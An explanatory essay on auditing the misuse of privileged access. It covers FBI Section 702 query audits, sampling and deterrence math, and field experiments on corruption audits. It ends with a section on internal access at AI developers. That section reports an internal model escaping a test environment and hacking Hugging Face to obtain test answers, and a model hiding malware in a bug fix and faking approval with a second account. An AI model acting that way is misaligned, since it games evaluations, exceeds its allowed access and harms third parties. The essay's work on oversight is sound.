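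The definition of an error also changes. The FBI's audits tested only the query standard, whereas the 1.4 per cent figure includes procedural breaches such as missing approvals. Counting only breaches of the query standard gives 0.7 per cent. The overall incident rate for all agencies, an older official measure that ODNI calls an imperfect proxy, is worse still. It fell from 33.54 to 6.91 per cent between the first two periods, but it divides every kind of error by the average number of phone numbers and accounts under surveillance.

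The National Security Division usually reviewed 20 to 30 field offices a year, often looking at about 90 days of queries in each. It gave priority to large offices and visited some small ones only every four years. The pandemic also reduced the number of visits. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff therefore concluded that it is difficult to validly analyze trends in the overall rates.

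The improvement is still probably real. The same division applied the same test throughout, and the share of reviewed queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and below 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 law. The FBI's second audit was also designed to test specific changes made in 2021, when the FBI stopped its systems from searching Section 702 material unless the user chose to include it and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries.

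### How one mistake becomes thousands

The FBI's batch tool lets a user run many search terms at once under a single justification. In one case, staff used it to search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The National Security Division traced tens of thousands of faulty queries in 2019–21 to batch jobs.

The counting rule magnifies this. If an analyst searches for 50 phone numbers in one batch and two fail the standard, reviewers count all 50 queries as breaches. An office with one careless batch can therefore look far worse than one where several people make separate mistakes.

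Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose an auditor samples whole groups of *m* queries, such as batches. Let *ρ* (rho) measure how alike the queries in a group are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than they resemble other queries, and 1 if every group is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. The loss of information is called the design effect:

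1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of queries in the sample by the design effect gives the number of independent queries that would have been equally informative. For 1,000 queries in 20 batches of 50:

| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 |

If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a sample of 1,000 independent queries has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With a *ρ* of 0.2, the margin is about 4.4 points, almost as large as the error rate.

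When reviewers count a whole batch as faulty because of one term, *ρ* is 1 by definition. If 5 per cent of batches are faulty, an auditor who reads 20 batches, or 1,000 queries, has a 36 per cent chance of finding no faults.

A single person can have the same effect as a batch. Between December 2023 and May 2024 the official error rate was 5.29 per cent, but about 70 per cent of the errors came from one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. Without that analyst the rate would have been 1.61 per cent, so if the reviewers had skipped the analyst's office that time, the FBI's error rate would have appeared to be about a third as high.

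Drawing individual queries at random from the whole FBI avoids the design effect. In one review after the 2024 law, the National Security Division randomly sampled 498 queries labelled as concerning foreigners, from 45 field offices and seven headquarters units, and found four breaches. But even a perfect random sample gives only the error rate for its period, and that rate jumps whenever someone runs a large bad batch. Auditors could publish the number of people and decisions behind the errors next to the number of queries. The donor search would count as one decision and 19,000 queries. Both figures matter, because each query named someone whose messages the FBI had no good reason to look for.

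The FBI's rise from 82 to 96 per cent is too large for clustering to explain. If the audit office drew its queries individually, each figure has a margin of error of under two percentage points. Even if clustering multiplied the sampling variance by 10.8, chance would rarely produce a gap of 14 points.

### Reading every query about an American

In 2023 the surveillance court welcomed the FBI's progress but noted that the Justice Department could examine only a fraction of its queries, so serious violations might have gone undetected. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, passed on 20 April 2024, addressed this for the most sensitive searches by requiring the Department to audit every query that the FBI identified as concerning an American, within 180 days of the query. The National Security Division now starts auditing each week's queries the following week.

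In the first year it found 127 breaches in 9,089 queries. Of the 68 that failed the query standard, 37 were typing errors. In another 13, the user left out an agreed limit or searched too broadly, and in 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Most of the other 59 breaches were missing approvals, and many of these came in the first two months, when the rule was new.

A random sample of 300 would have measured the overall error rate fairly well, but with a 55 per cent chance of including none of the 18 unjustified searches. The full review found every unjustified search that the lawyers could recognise, so the FBI could deal with each one.

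Reviewing every query was feasible because FBI staff were running far fewer of them. In the year to November 2021, they ran almost 3 million queries about Americans. If each took an hour to review, the Department would have needed about 1,500 people working for a year. At the same rate, four or five people could review the 9,089 queries in a year.

### Queries missing from the full review

The law covers only queries that the FBI labels as concerning Americans, so it misses queries about Americans that are mislabelled. To find them, the National Security Division has to sample the other queries. In the random sample of 498 and a further 10,667 queries from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, it found 66 that were about Americans, or 0.6 per cent. Nearly all of them were run without the required approval. One user with outdated guidance was responsible for 37.

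The 10,667 queries came from periods of only 60 to 90 days, so the whole FBI could plausibly run 100,000 queries about foreigners a year. If 0.6 per cent of those were mislabelled, the full review would miss about 600 queries about Americans. Each would break the rules because of its label, even if the search was justified. Adding them to the 127 known breaches would raise the error rate for queries about Americans from 1.4 to about 7.5 per cent. Excluding the user with the old guidance would lower it to about 4 per cent. Both figures rest on a guess about the total number of queries about foreigners, which the FBI could publish.

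Since 2014, the FBI's main system had let users filter their results to messages involving a particular participant. Government lawyers noticed this filter while visiting a field office in August 2024, and by February 2025 they had decided that each use was a new query. The system had not logged these queries, so nobody can say how many there were or how many concerned Americans. The Department had the filter switched off until the FBI changed it to record each use and ask for the usual approvals.

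The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff thought the privacy risk was small, because the filter almost always showed part of what the original search had already found. That is reasonable if the original search was lawful. But a search for a foreign suspect is subject to lighter rules than a search for the suspect's American cousin, and the filter allowed a search for the cousin without the extra safeguards.

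### Duplicate audits and too few auditors

The FBI's audit office also began reading every query about an American, because the law let the Department's audits end once the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process. Each query is now checked once before the search and twice afterwards.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found the two later audits largely duplicative. The audit office's national security unit had three FBI employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. The contract was due to end in 2026. A January 2025 hiring freeze delayed recruitment. The FBI then moved the office into its Inspection Division, and the office's head resigned. Witnesses from the National Security Division said the auditors lacked the expertise to decide alone what the court must be told.

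Two independent readings of the same files can in principle show how many errors both readers missed, as in the example of Anna and Ben. The auditors' and lawyers' readings cannot show this because they are not independent. The lawyers look at the auditors' worksheet before contacting an agent, to avoid asking the same questions twice. The inspector general considered comparing the results but decided that it was impractical, partly because each side's work affected the other's.

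The inspector general recommended that the National Security Division keep reading every query, and that the FBI's auditors review other matters or check a sample. This makes sense for a second audit, because a random sample is enough to estimate how often the division was wrong, and the auditors would have time to audit the use of other surveillance powers.

### Are agents now searching too little?

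The number of FBI queries about Americans fell from 2,964,643 in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the next year, then 57,094, and then 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The following year it rose to 7,413. These figures count each search term once, which is why the last two are lower than the 9,089 queries that the lawyers read.

The number of searches fell for several reasons. The 2021 peak came almost entirely from a few large batches that one user ran to find possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. Later that year, the FBI stopped searching Section 702 material by default. The surveillance court welcomed the drop itself because fewer searches intrude on fewer people.

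FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were also avoiding searches they should make. They blamed the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline, and some had heard colleagues talk of "FISA jail". The fear seems out of proportion. The FBI judged more than 800 matters under its discipline rules between June 2023 and November 2024. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for possible intentional misconduct. But some staff waited months for a decision, and the wait may discourage searches even when staff are cleared.

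There is little evidence that agents run too few searches. No one who ran queries told the inspector general that they were personally reluctant to do so, and neither the FBI nor the Department has studied the reasons for the fall in searches. An auditor could check by taking a random sample of open investigations and asking an experienced analyst, who does not know what the agents did, which searches the rules would have allowed. Comparing the answers with the logs would show how many useful searches agents had skipped. An audit of queries alone cannot find skipped searches because they leave no record.

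### The dispute in 2026

The inspector general warned that a single year of results could not show that the FBI's problems were over, given its history. Audits in the first years of Section 702 had also found no significant trouble, and errors began to rise only in about 2016. The April 2026 review added little time to the record, since its main compliance figure came from the same year, but it showed that the riskier kinds of search had increased. Queries run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839. The FBI thought this was because staff had become more familiar with the rules, but it had not studied the reasons.

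Supporters of the programme took the review as strong evidence for renewing the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) stressed the high compliance rate and the threats that queries had helped to stop. The oversight board had too few members to vote on the review, which therefore carries only the staff's authority.

Critics think the compliance rates are high partly because auditors cannot see some searches. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a hearing that, according to the surveillance court, queries were "over 99 percent compliant". The court had reported a rate of 99.1 per cent in March 2025, but the figure came from the Justice Department's own review of 17 field offices. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the agencies used filters to read Americans' messages without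 logging queries, so no audit or yearly count included these searches.

In March 2026 the court objected to such filters, although it approved another year of surveillance. According to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which quotes WIRED, the government had not published the ruling seven months later, after its own deadline for reviewing it had passed. Until the government publishes the ruling, outsiders cannot tell how much of the criticism concerns the FBI filter that the Department approved after changes in 2025.

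More than two dozen advocacy groups want a warrant requirement for reading Americans' messages. In a letter described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they cite searches for protesters, journalists and members of Congress. A judge from outside the agency would have to give approval before anyone saw the messages. The requirement would do nothing about searches that staff mislabel or never log, because no one would bring those to the judge.

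The law lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on changes. The House had voted in April to extend it to 2029, but in June the Senate refused to take up the bill. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under the court's last approval, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November Congress had still not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

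The 2024 law's requirement that the Department audit every query about an American was due to end on 20 April 2026. The inspector general urged the Department to continue the audits after that date, and the FBI agreed in September 2025 to keep working with the Department to review every query. The House bill would add a monthly ODNI review of the same queries, as a fourth check on each one.

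## Whether the chance of being audited changes behaviour

FBI staff know that a lawyer will read every search they label as concerning an American. They now run a tiny fraction of the number of such searches they ran in 2021, though the audits are only one of the reasons. Most people who use secret powers face much lighter checks. If inspectors open three files in every hundred, months later, an officer tempted to look up a neighbour can expect that nobody will ever read the record.

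### The deterrence condition

Economists who study crime, following Gary Becker's work of 1968, assume that people weigh the gain from an offence against its likely cost. On that assumption, an audit deters an abuse if

*s* × *r* × *P* > *G*

Here *s* is the chance that the auditor samples the file, *r* is the chance that the reader recognises the abuse and can prove it, *P* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain. The penalty and the gain are measured on the same scale, by how much each matters to the person. Because the terms on the left are multiplied together, an audit with no penalty deters nobody, however many files the auditor reads.

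Suppose an auditor samples 3 per cent of files. To deter a single abuse, the penalty must be more than about 33 times the gain if the auditor notices every abuse in the sample, and about 67 times if the auditor notices only half. For someone tempted to look up a former partner's new address, losing a career might well be 67 times worse than going without the address, but a talk with a supervisor would not be.

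An officer who repeats an abuse is more likely to be caught. The auditor has a 3 per cent chance of picking a single abuse, but about a 46 per cent chance of picking at least one of 20, by the formula used earlier for finding a breach. The officer has also gained 20 times, though, so if the auditor penalises only the sampled file, the twentieth abuse is as worthwhile to the officer as the first.

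An officer's expected penalty rises sharply if one finding of abuse leads the auditor to read everything that officer did. If the auditor misses nothing and each abuse carries a separate penalty, an officer who commits 20 abuses can expect 0.6 penalties without the follow-up and about nine with it. Each penalty then has to be only a little over twice the gain from an abuse to deter the officer. The follow-up also takes little extra work, because the auditor does it only after finding an abuse.

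### Why predictable checks fail

The condition treats the chance of selection as a fixed number, but people try to guess which files an inspector will read. Game theorists call this the inspection game. If an inspector always visits office A, staff at office B can break the rules without being caught. If the inspector notices and switches to B, staff at A can do the same. No fixed timetable works for long, so the inspector does best to choose at random.

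Offices need not have equal chances of being visited. Suppose the inspector can make one visit a week, and a penalty means a loss of 10 for anyone, while an abuse brings a gain of 2 at office A and 6 at office B. The chance of a visit must then exceed 20 per cent at A and 60 per cent at B. Equal chances of 50 per cent deter abuse at A but not at B. A draw that gives A a 30 per cent chance and B a 70 per cent chance deters it at both, although one office goes unvisited every week. Staff can know these odds, as long as they can't learn the result of the draw.

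The inspector must also keep sampling when nothing seems wrong. An inspector who can decide each week whether to sample will be tempted to skip offices that have behaved well for years, and once staff notice, abuse becomes worthwhile again. A legal duty to take a random sample every year, like the one on the American tax inspector general, removes that temptation.

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) describes a study of Puerto Rico, where municipalities can foresee when auditors will come. Municipalities audited just before an election had about 67 per cent less corruption than those audited just after one. In later audits the two groups were equally corrupt. Mayors may have limited corruption only while an audit could cost them votes. But the study compared audits at different points in the election cycle, so it is only indirect evidence that random audits would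 have worked better.

### Raising the chance of an audit

The clearest experiment is Olken's (2007) *Monitoring Corruption*, which studied 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that the government audit agency would audit their project. The others faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4 per cent.

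Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug sample holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to learn how much material goes missing when nobody steals. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

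About 28 per cent of the spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19 per cent in villages expecting a guaranteed audit. Olken estimates the effect at about eight percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly zero to 17. The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit, because villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit.

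The chance of an audit had risen 25-fold, but most of the losses continued. The quality of the evidence and the likely penalty help to explain why. Auditors reported some fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly lapses in procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, which could not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the likelier penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The audits had most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent of spending went missing in those villages when they expected an audit.

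Some of the abuse may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project in audited villages than elsewhere. Officials under scrutiny may instead have wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards favouritism, partly because the audits did not similarly increase jobs for other well-connected villagers, but he regards the evidence as only suggestive.

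Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery, using the machinery of a national money lottery. In an experiment designed with Litschig and Zamboni, the agency randomly selected 120 municipalities in May 2009 and wrote to their mayors that auditors would come to 30 of the municipalities a year later. This gave them a 25 per cent chance of an audit, compared with about 5 per cent elsewhere.

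The higher audit risk reduced the share of purchasing contracts with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on health services, where patients complained of absent doctors and closed clinics, or on a cash benefit for poor families.

The threat of an audit was the same in all three areas, so the difference in results must come from other factors. Officials who rig a contract leave a paper trail and can go to prison. A clinic worker can dispute a patient's complaint, and the worst penalty is losing the job. Benefit claimants mostly followed the rules anyway, probably because neighbours and local managers could see how many children they had and roughly what they earned. The researchers could not rule out that officials moved their corruption to money the federal auditors do not check, or postponed it until the risk fell again.

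Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the same lottery to measure the effects of past audits. They compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Both groups had faced the same odds in the latest draw, but corruption was about 8 per cent lower in those with an earlier audit. Past audits also made legal action 20 per cent more likely. They had no effect on ordinary mismanagement.

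Avis and colleagues think that mayors judge the risk of an audit partly from experience, including other people's, since an earlier audit should hardly have mattered to mayors who knew the exact odds. An additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in places with local media, where a mayor was most likely to hear about it. In their model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the overall effect. An oversight body can therefore deter some misconduct without reading more files, by making sure that people hear about the audits it has done.

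Audits can also discourage the activity being audited. *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018) found that Brazilian mayors facing a higher chance of audit asked for less money for infrastructure. Some of the money they didn't request might have gone to campaign donors, but some would have paid for useful roads. FBI officials similarly worry that agents avoid justified searches.

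### Who pays the auditor

Even constant audits may not deter an institution if its auditors do not report what they see. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to submit an annual audit, for which the auditor was supposed to visit three times and take readings. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors probably took none.

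In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years in an experiment with 473 factories. A randomly chosen half of the factories were each randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of each auditor's readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings.

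Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard, often by a small margin. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the factory was not paying them. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest cut most, as one would expect, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

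The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. Paying them for each fault they found, by contrast, would encourage them to exaggerate. Brazil's agency pays its auditors well, sends them in teams and gives no bonus for finding irregularities.

Most overseers of secret powers are public officials, so the police force or intelligence service does not pay them directly. But the government that runs the service usually sets their budget, and sometimes their remit, as Denmark's defence minister did for TET. The Gujarat trial is another reason to have an oversight body's files read a second time, because even an auditor with no wish to cheat may otherwise come to favour the answer that causes least trouble.

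Managers can weaken monitoring as well. Litschig and Zamboni describe a scheme in India in which an outside organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Attendance improved at first, but after 18 months the scheme had stopped working because its administrators had undermined it.

### Hospital records and police databases

Hospital staff who look up a colleague's illness use privileged access in much the same way as an officer who looks up a neighbour. The patient usually doesn't know, but the hospital's computer logs the access. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied a large American medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees in seven months of 2018 for opening patient records without permission.

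The hospital emailed 219 of these staff, chosen at random, on the night of the access to say that it had noticed and that this was a violation of privacy. It sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned staff (2 per cent) repeated the violation, compared with 90 of those not warned (40 per cent). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the prompt message alone was enough to reduce repeat violations, perhaps because staff assumed that more serious consequences would follow.

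The published report's title calls the trial "nonrandomized", although the text says the hospital chose the employees at random. Its description of the statistics refers to Medicaid costs, which have nothing to do with the study. SC Magazine's *Email warnings to healthcare employees after a PHI breach* identifies one of the three researchers as the chief executive of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The gap between 2 and 40 per cent is hard to explain by chance, but a second hospital should repeat the test.

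The trial also measured the effect of being caught, not the effect of knowing that one might be. The hospital caught these people because it monitored access continuously. If it had read a random 3 per cent of its logs, it would have found only about 13 of the 444 first offences and could have warned only those 13 people. The evidence on the effect of possible detection is mostly testimony. A hospital IT expert interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture* said that knowing about the audit trail gave people another reason not to open records.

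There is no comparable experiment for police databases, and recent cases show that each part of the condition can be weak. IBTimes UK's *Ottawa Police Scandal* reports that one Ottawa officer ran 69 unauthorised searches, including on women he had met at the gym. A second officer, accused of running 77, gave "boredom" as one reason and acknowledged knowing that the searches were prohibited.

A 3 per cent random sample would have had an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the first officer's searches, but a reader would have seen only an ordinary licence-plate check. Investigators recognised the abuse by comparing the searches with the force's records, which showed no police contact with any of the people on those days. A computer could make that comparison for every search and could also flag searches by off-duty officers. Flagging off-duty searches would have exposed a New Zealand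 officer who, Williams reports in *Officer claims 1700 off-duty checks of people's police files*, made 1,700 of them and thought they were the mark of a good police officer.

Penalties vary widely. IOPC's *Cumbria investigator sentenced for sharing sensitive police information* (2026) reports that an English court jailed a police investigator for four months for looking up and passing on records. The New Zealand police treated their officer's case as an employment matter, although the watchdog had also recommended a criminal investigation. Head Topics' *NSW Police Leaked Domestic Violence Victims' Data, Watchdog Finds* reports that the New South Wales police watchdog reviewed complaints against 126 officers over the seven months to March 2026 and made sustained findings against 23. Prosecutors charged two, and most of the rest received counselling, coaching or a reprimand. One officer had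 given a domestic violence victim's address to the accused.

Putting those figures into the condition gives a rough illustration. If an auditor samples 3 per cent of searches and recognises half of the abuses in the sample, and two in 23 of those lead to a criminal charge, an officer's chance of being charged for one improper search is about one in 770. Nobody knows the true odds, because most of the New South Wales cases may have begun with a suspicious victim or colleague rather than an audit.

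Victims and other outsiders catch some abuse that police miss. A Washington Post investigation, cited in STL.News' *Police Misconduct Cases Expose Oversight Gaps* (2026), identified at least 69 American officials accused or convicted of misusing licence-plate readers. In at least 15 cases, someone outside the police noticed first. A woman in San Jose, for example, became suspicious because her alleged abuser seemed to know where she was.

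The chance of being audited doesn't deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule. In 2026, San Francisco police found nearly 300 improper searches of their plate-reader data over about a year (CBS News, *Audit shows San Francisco police Flock license plate camera data accessed*). Analysts at a regional intelligence network had run the searches for agencies outside California, reportedly unaware that state law forbade it. These were only 0.005 per cent of all searches, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of them.

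### Money, rank and unlogged channels

The experiments worked well partly because they measured something physical. Olken could count the rocks in a road, and the engineers in Gujarat could measure the smoke again. No one can measure the harm of a secret search in the same way, and an auditor may find fewer unjustified searches only because officers have learned to write better files. An oversight body could still run a trial by telling randomly chosen units that it will read 30 per cent of their files next year instead of 3, and then using the same computer checks in every unit to count searches with no matching case.

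Publicity is also harder to use as a penalty when the powers are secret. Indonesian villagers heard the auditors' findings in person, and Brazilian voters could read about their mayor before an election. If an intelligence officer misuses a secret database, the public may never learn the officer's name or what happened. Any penalty then depends on managers, who may prefer to avoid a scandal.

The problem is worse when the offender is senior. The Western Journal's *California Hides Identity of 'High-Ranking' Cop Who Abused 'Confidential' State Database* describes an October 2026 report by the California State Auditor on a high-ranking officer who had used a confidential police database to look up six colleagues, a county supervisor and 65 vehicles advertised for sale, one of which a relative bought. State law kept the auditor from naming the officer or the agency. The agency took "appropriate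 personnel action", which the auditor did not describe, and the local prosecutor declined the case.

Sometimes an institution expects its staff to break the rules. California agencies reported 7,275 violations of the same database's rules in 2023, 6,789 of them by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which had used the database to check people applying to carry concealed weapons. Threatening to punish individual clerks would have changed little while the department expected them to run the checks. Brazil's mayors were also leaders, but they answered to federal prosecutors and voters, whereas the head of a secret service may answer only to a minister who approved the practice.

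Logs don't always show who acted, because people sometimes use each other's logins. Anyone who does this also passes the risk of punishment to the login's owner. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse said that the staff all knew their leader's code and used it to correct mistakes. *Analysis of clinical research coordinator (CRC) deviation from assigned responsibilities* reports a survey in Sichuan in which three-quarters of 202 respondents said that research coordinators commonly used doctors' accounts to write or change medical records.

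Others use a system that the auditor does not check. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* describes a New York investigator who got a Fire Department official to run a facial recognition search on a demonstrator. A judge later found that this clearly broke police policy. In London, about 375 police accounts were active on a crime-reporting platform that the Metropolitan Police had never formally approved. Professional Security's *Data protection watchdog reprimands Met* reports that the force could not produce an audit trail for it. Anyone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could have used the platform, though nothing suggests that officers chose it for that reason.

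A fall in recorded misuse after a new audit can mean that people have stopped misusing their powers or that they have switched to forms of misuse the audit doesn't cover. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to track the likely alternatives over the same period. Olken did this by asking households whether they had worked on the road and whether they were related to the officials in charge.

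## Who has internal access at AI developers, and what records exist

The misused police and hospital databases recorded most searches, even if nobody read the records. AI developers decide for themselves what to record about internal access. Internal access means that a developer's own staff or systems use models, versions without safeguards, or findings that the public cannot reach. Most of what outsiders know about internal access comes from the companies, which disclosed more in 2026 after a series of security incidents.

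### What insiders can use

Developers train some models that they never sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making heavy internal use of Model 2 for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the company's view that Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which Anthropic offered only by invitation. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

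In May and June 2026, OpenAI also trained several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, Internal Model 1, was mainly responsible for the best-known incident of the summer. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test.

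Staff can also use model versions without safeguards. A public model refuses some requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others, such as requests for help with malware. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. They also switch off the classifiers to find out what a finished model can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 in this state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, states that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the worst case, the model hid malware inside a genuine bug fix, offered it to a software project, and used a second account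 to fake approval for the change. An employee with the same version could ask for such an attack on purpose.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, with no safeguards and no logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. According to rud.is, two people must approve any access. But Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, and says they do not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that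 level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state.

In the newest case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes their statement: "We have restricted access to these findings". They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend this research, but they appear to be continuing it.

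The public does not know how many people can still read the cryptography findings, or whether anyone records who reads them. A log of who opened the documents would help less than a log of who used a model, because a person who has understood a mathematical weakness can use it without opening the document again.

Many people with internal access are not employees. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors held conversations with Claude or rated its answers while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a vendor's system to reach the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* apparently describes the same incident and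 says that the users belonged to a private online forum.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, also have internal access. Agents can start other agents, so one employee's request may lead to thousands of actions that no person chose individually.

Few figures on internal access are routinely public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that each developer disclose roughly how many employees can use its internal models, how senior they are, and whether some have more access than others. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders, because the details could help competitors or attackers.

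### Private advantage and power

An employee could use an unreleased model to trade shares or, with the safeguards off, to break into a former partner's accounts. Kwon and Casper point out that staff with the right permissions can change an internal AI system's standing instructions, and so could make it cause harm, deliberately or by mistake. The cases Anthropic has disclosed are mostly accidents, and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview did so without authorization. This is only weak evidence that staff behave well, because asking an unreleased model for investment advice looks much like any other session and few outsiders have read the logs.

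What counts as misuse is also less clear than in policing. A police officer may search a database only for purposes the law allows, but a company owns its model and can let staff use it for almost anything legal. Employees who use the model to help the company gain an advantage may not be breaking any rule. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their best models to automate their own research, which would help the leading company pull further ahead. They also expect some companies to release less to the public to keep that lead.

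Stix and colleagues concentrate on the dangers that people could lose control of AI systems and that a company could accumulate power without outsiders noticing, eventually becoming able to disrupt democratic institutions. A few executives decide who may use the strongest models and for what. If agents also do the work, fewer colleagues could object or tell an oversight body, as the Danish whistleblowers did in 2019. The worst outcome is still speculative, but part of the premise is already true, since Anthropic uses a model it will not release to write code and generate data. Kwon and Casper make a more modest argument, which is harder to dispute, that a company's internal choices determine which models the public gets and when.

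In November 2026 this became a dispute inside the companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies doubt whether their strongest models are safe to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees feared executives would put commercial interests first. One option under discussion was to offer advanced models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications.

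Keeping a dangerous model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. It also means everyone checking the model works for the company or has its permission, whereas customers, journalists and researchers find faults in a released model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

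### What the companies log

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has surveyed developers on which safeguards they require when staff use their models widely. One option was to log all staff prompts and model answers and keep the logs for at least 30 days. In an early round, the Chinese company Zhipu AI ticked this and every other safeguard, including analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity. xAI ticked only the logging and said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use.

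OpenAI ticked none of the options and referred to its public safety framework. The framework requires extra safeguards during development only for models that have reached a "Critical" level of capability or that the company expects to reach it, and OpenAI said it had no such model. That answer is out of date, because OpenAI has since reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

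OpenAI gave the same answer in a later round of the Future of Life Institute survey, which also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the other companies ticked 30-day logging, one left it unticked, and one wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product and type of harm. All these answers are self-reported, and the survey did not check them against any logs.

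If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, an inspector who came once a year could sample only about a twelfth of the year's sessions. Police and intelligence agencies usually keep files long enough for an auditor to read them a year later.

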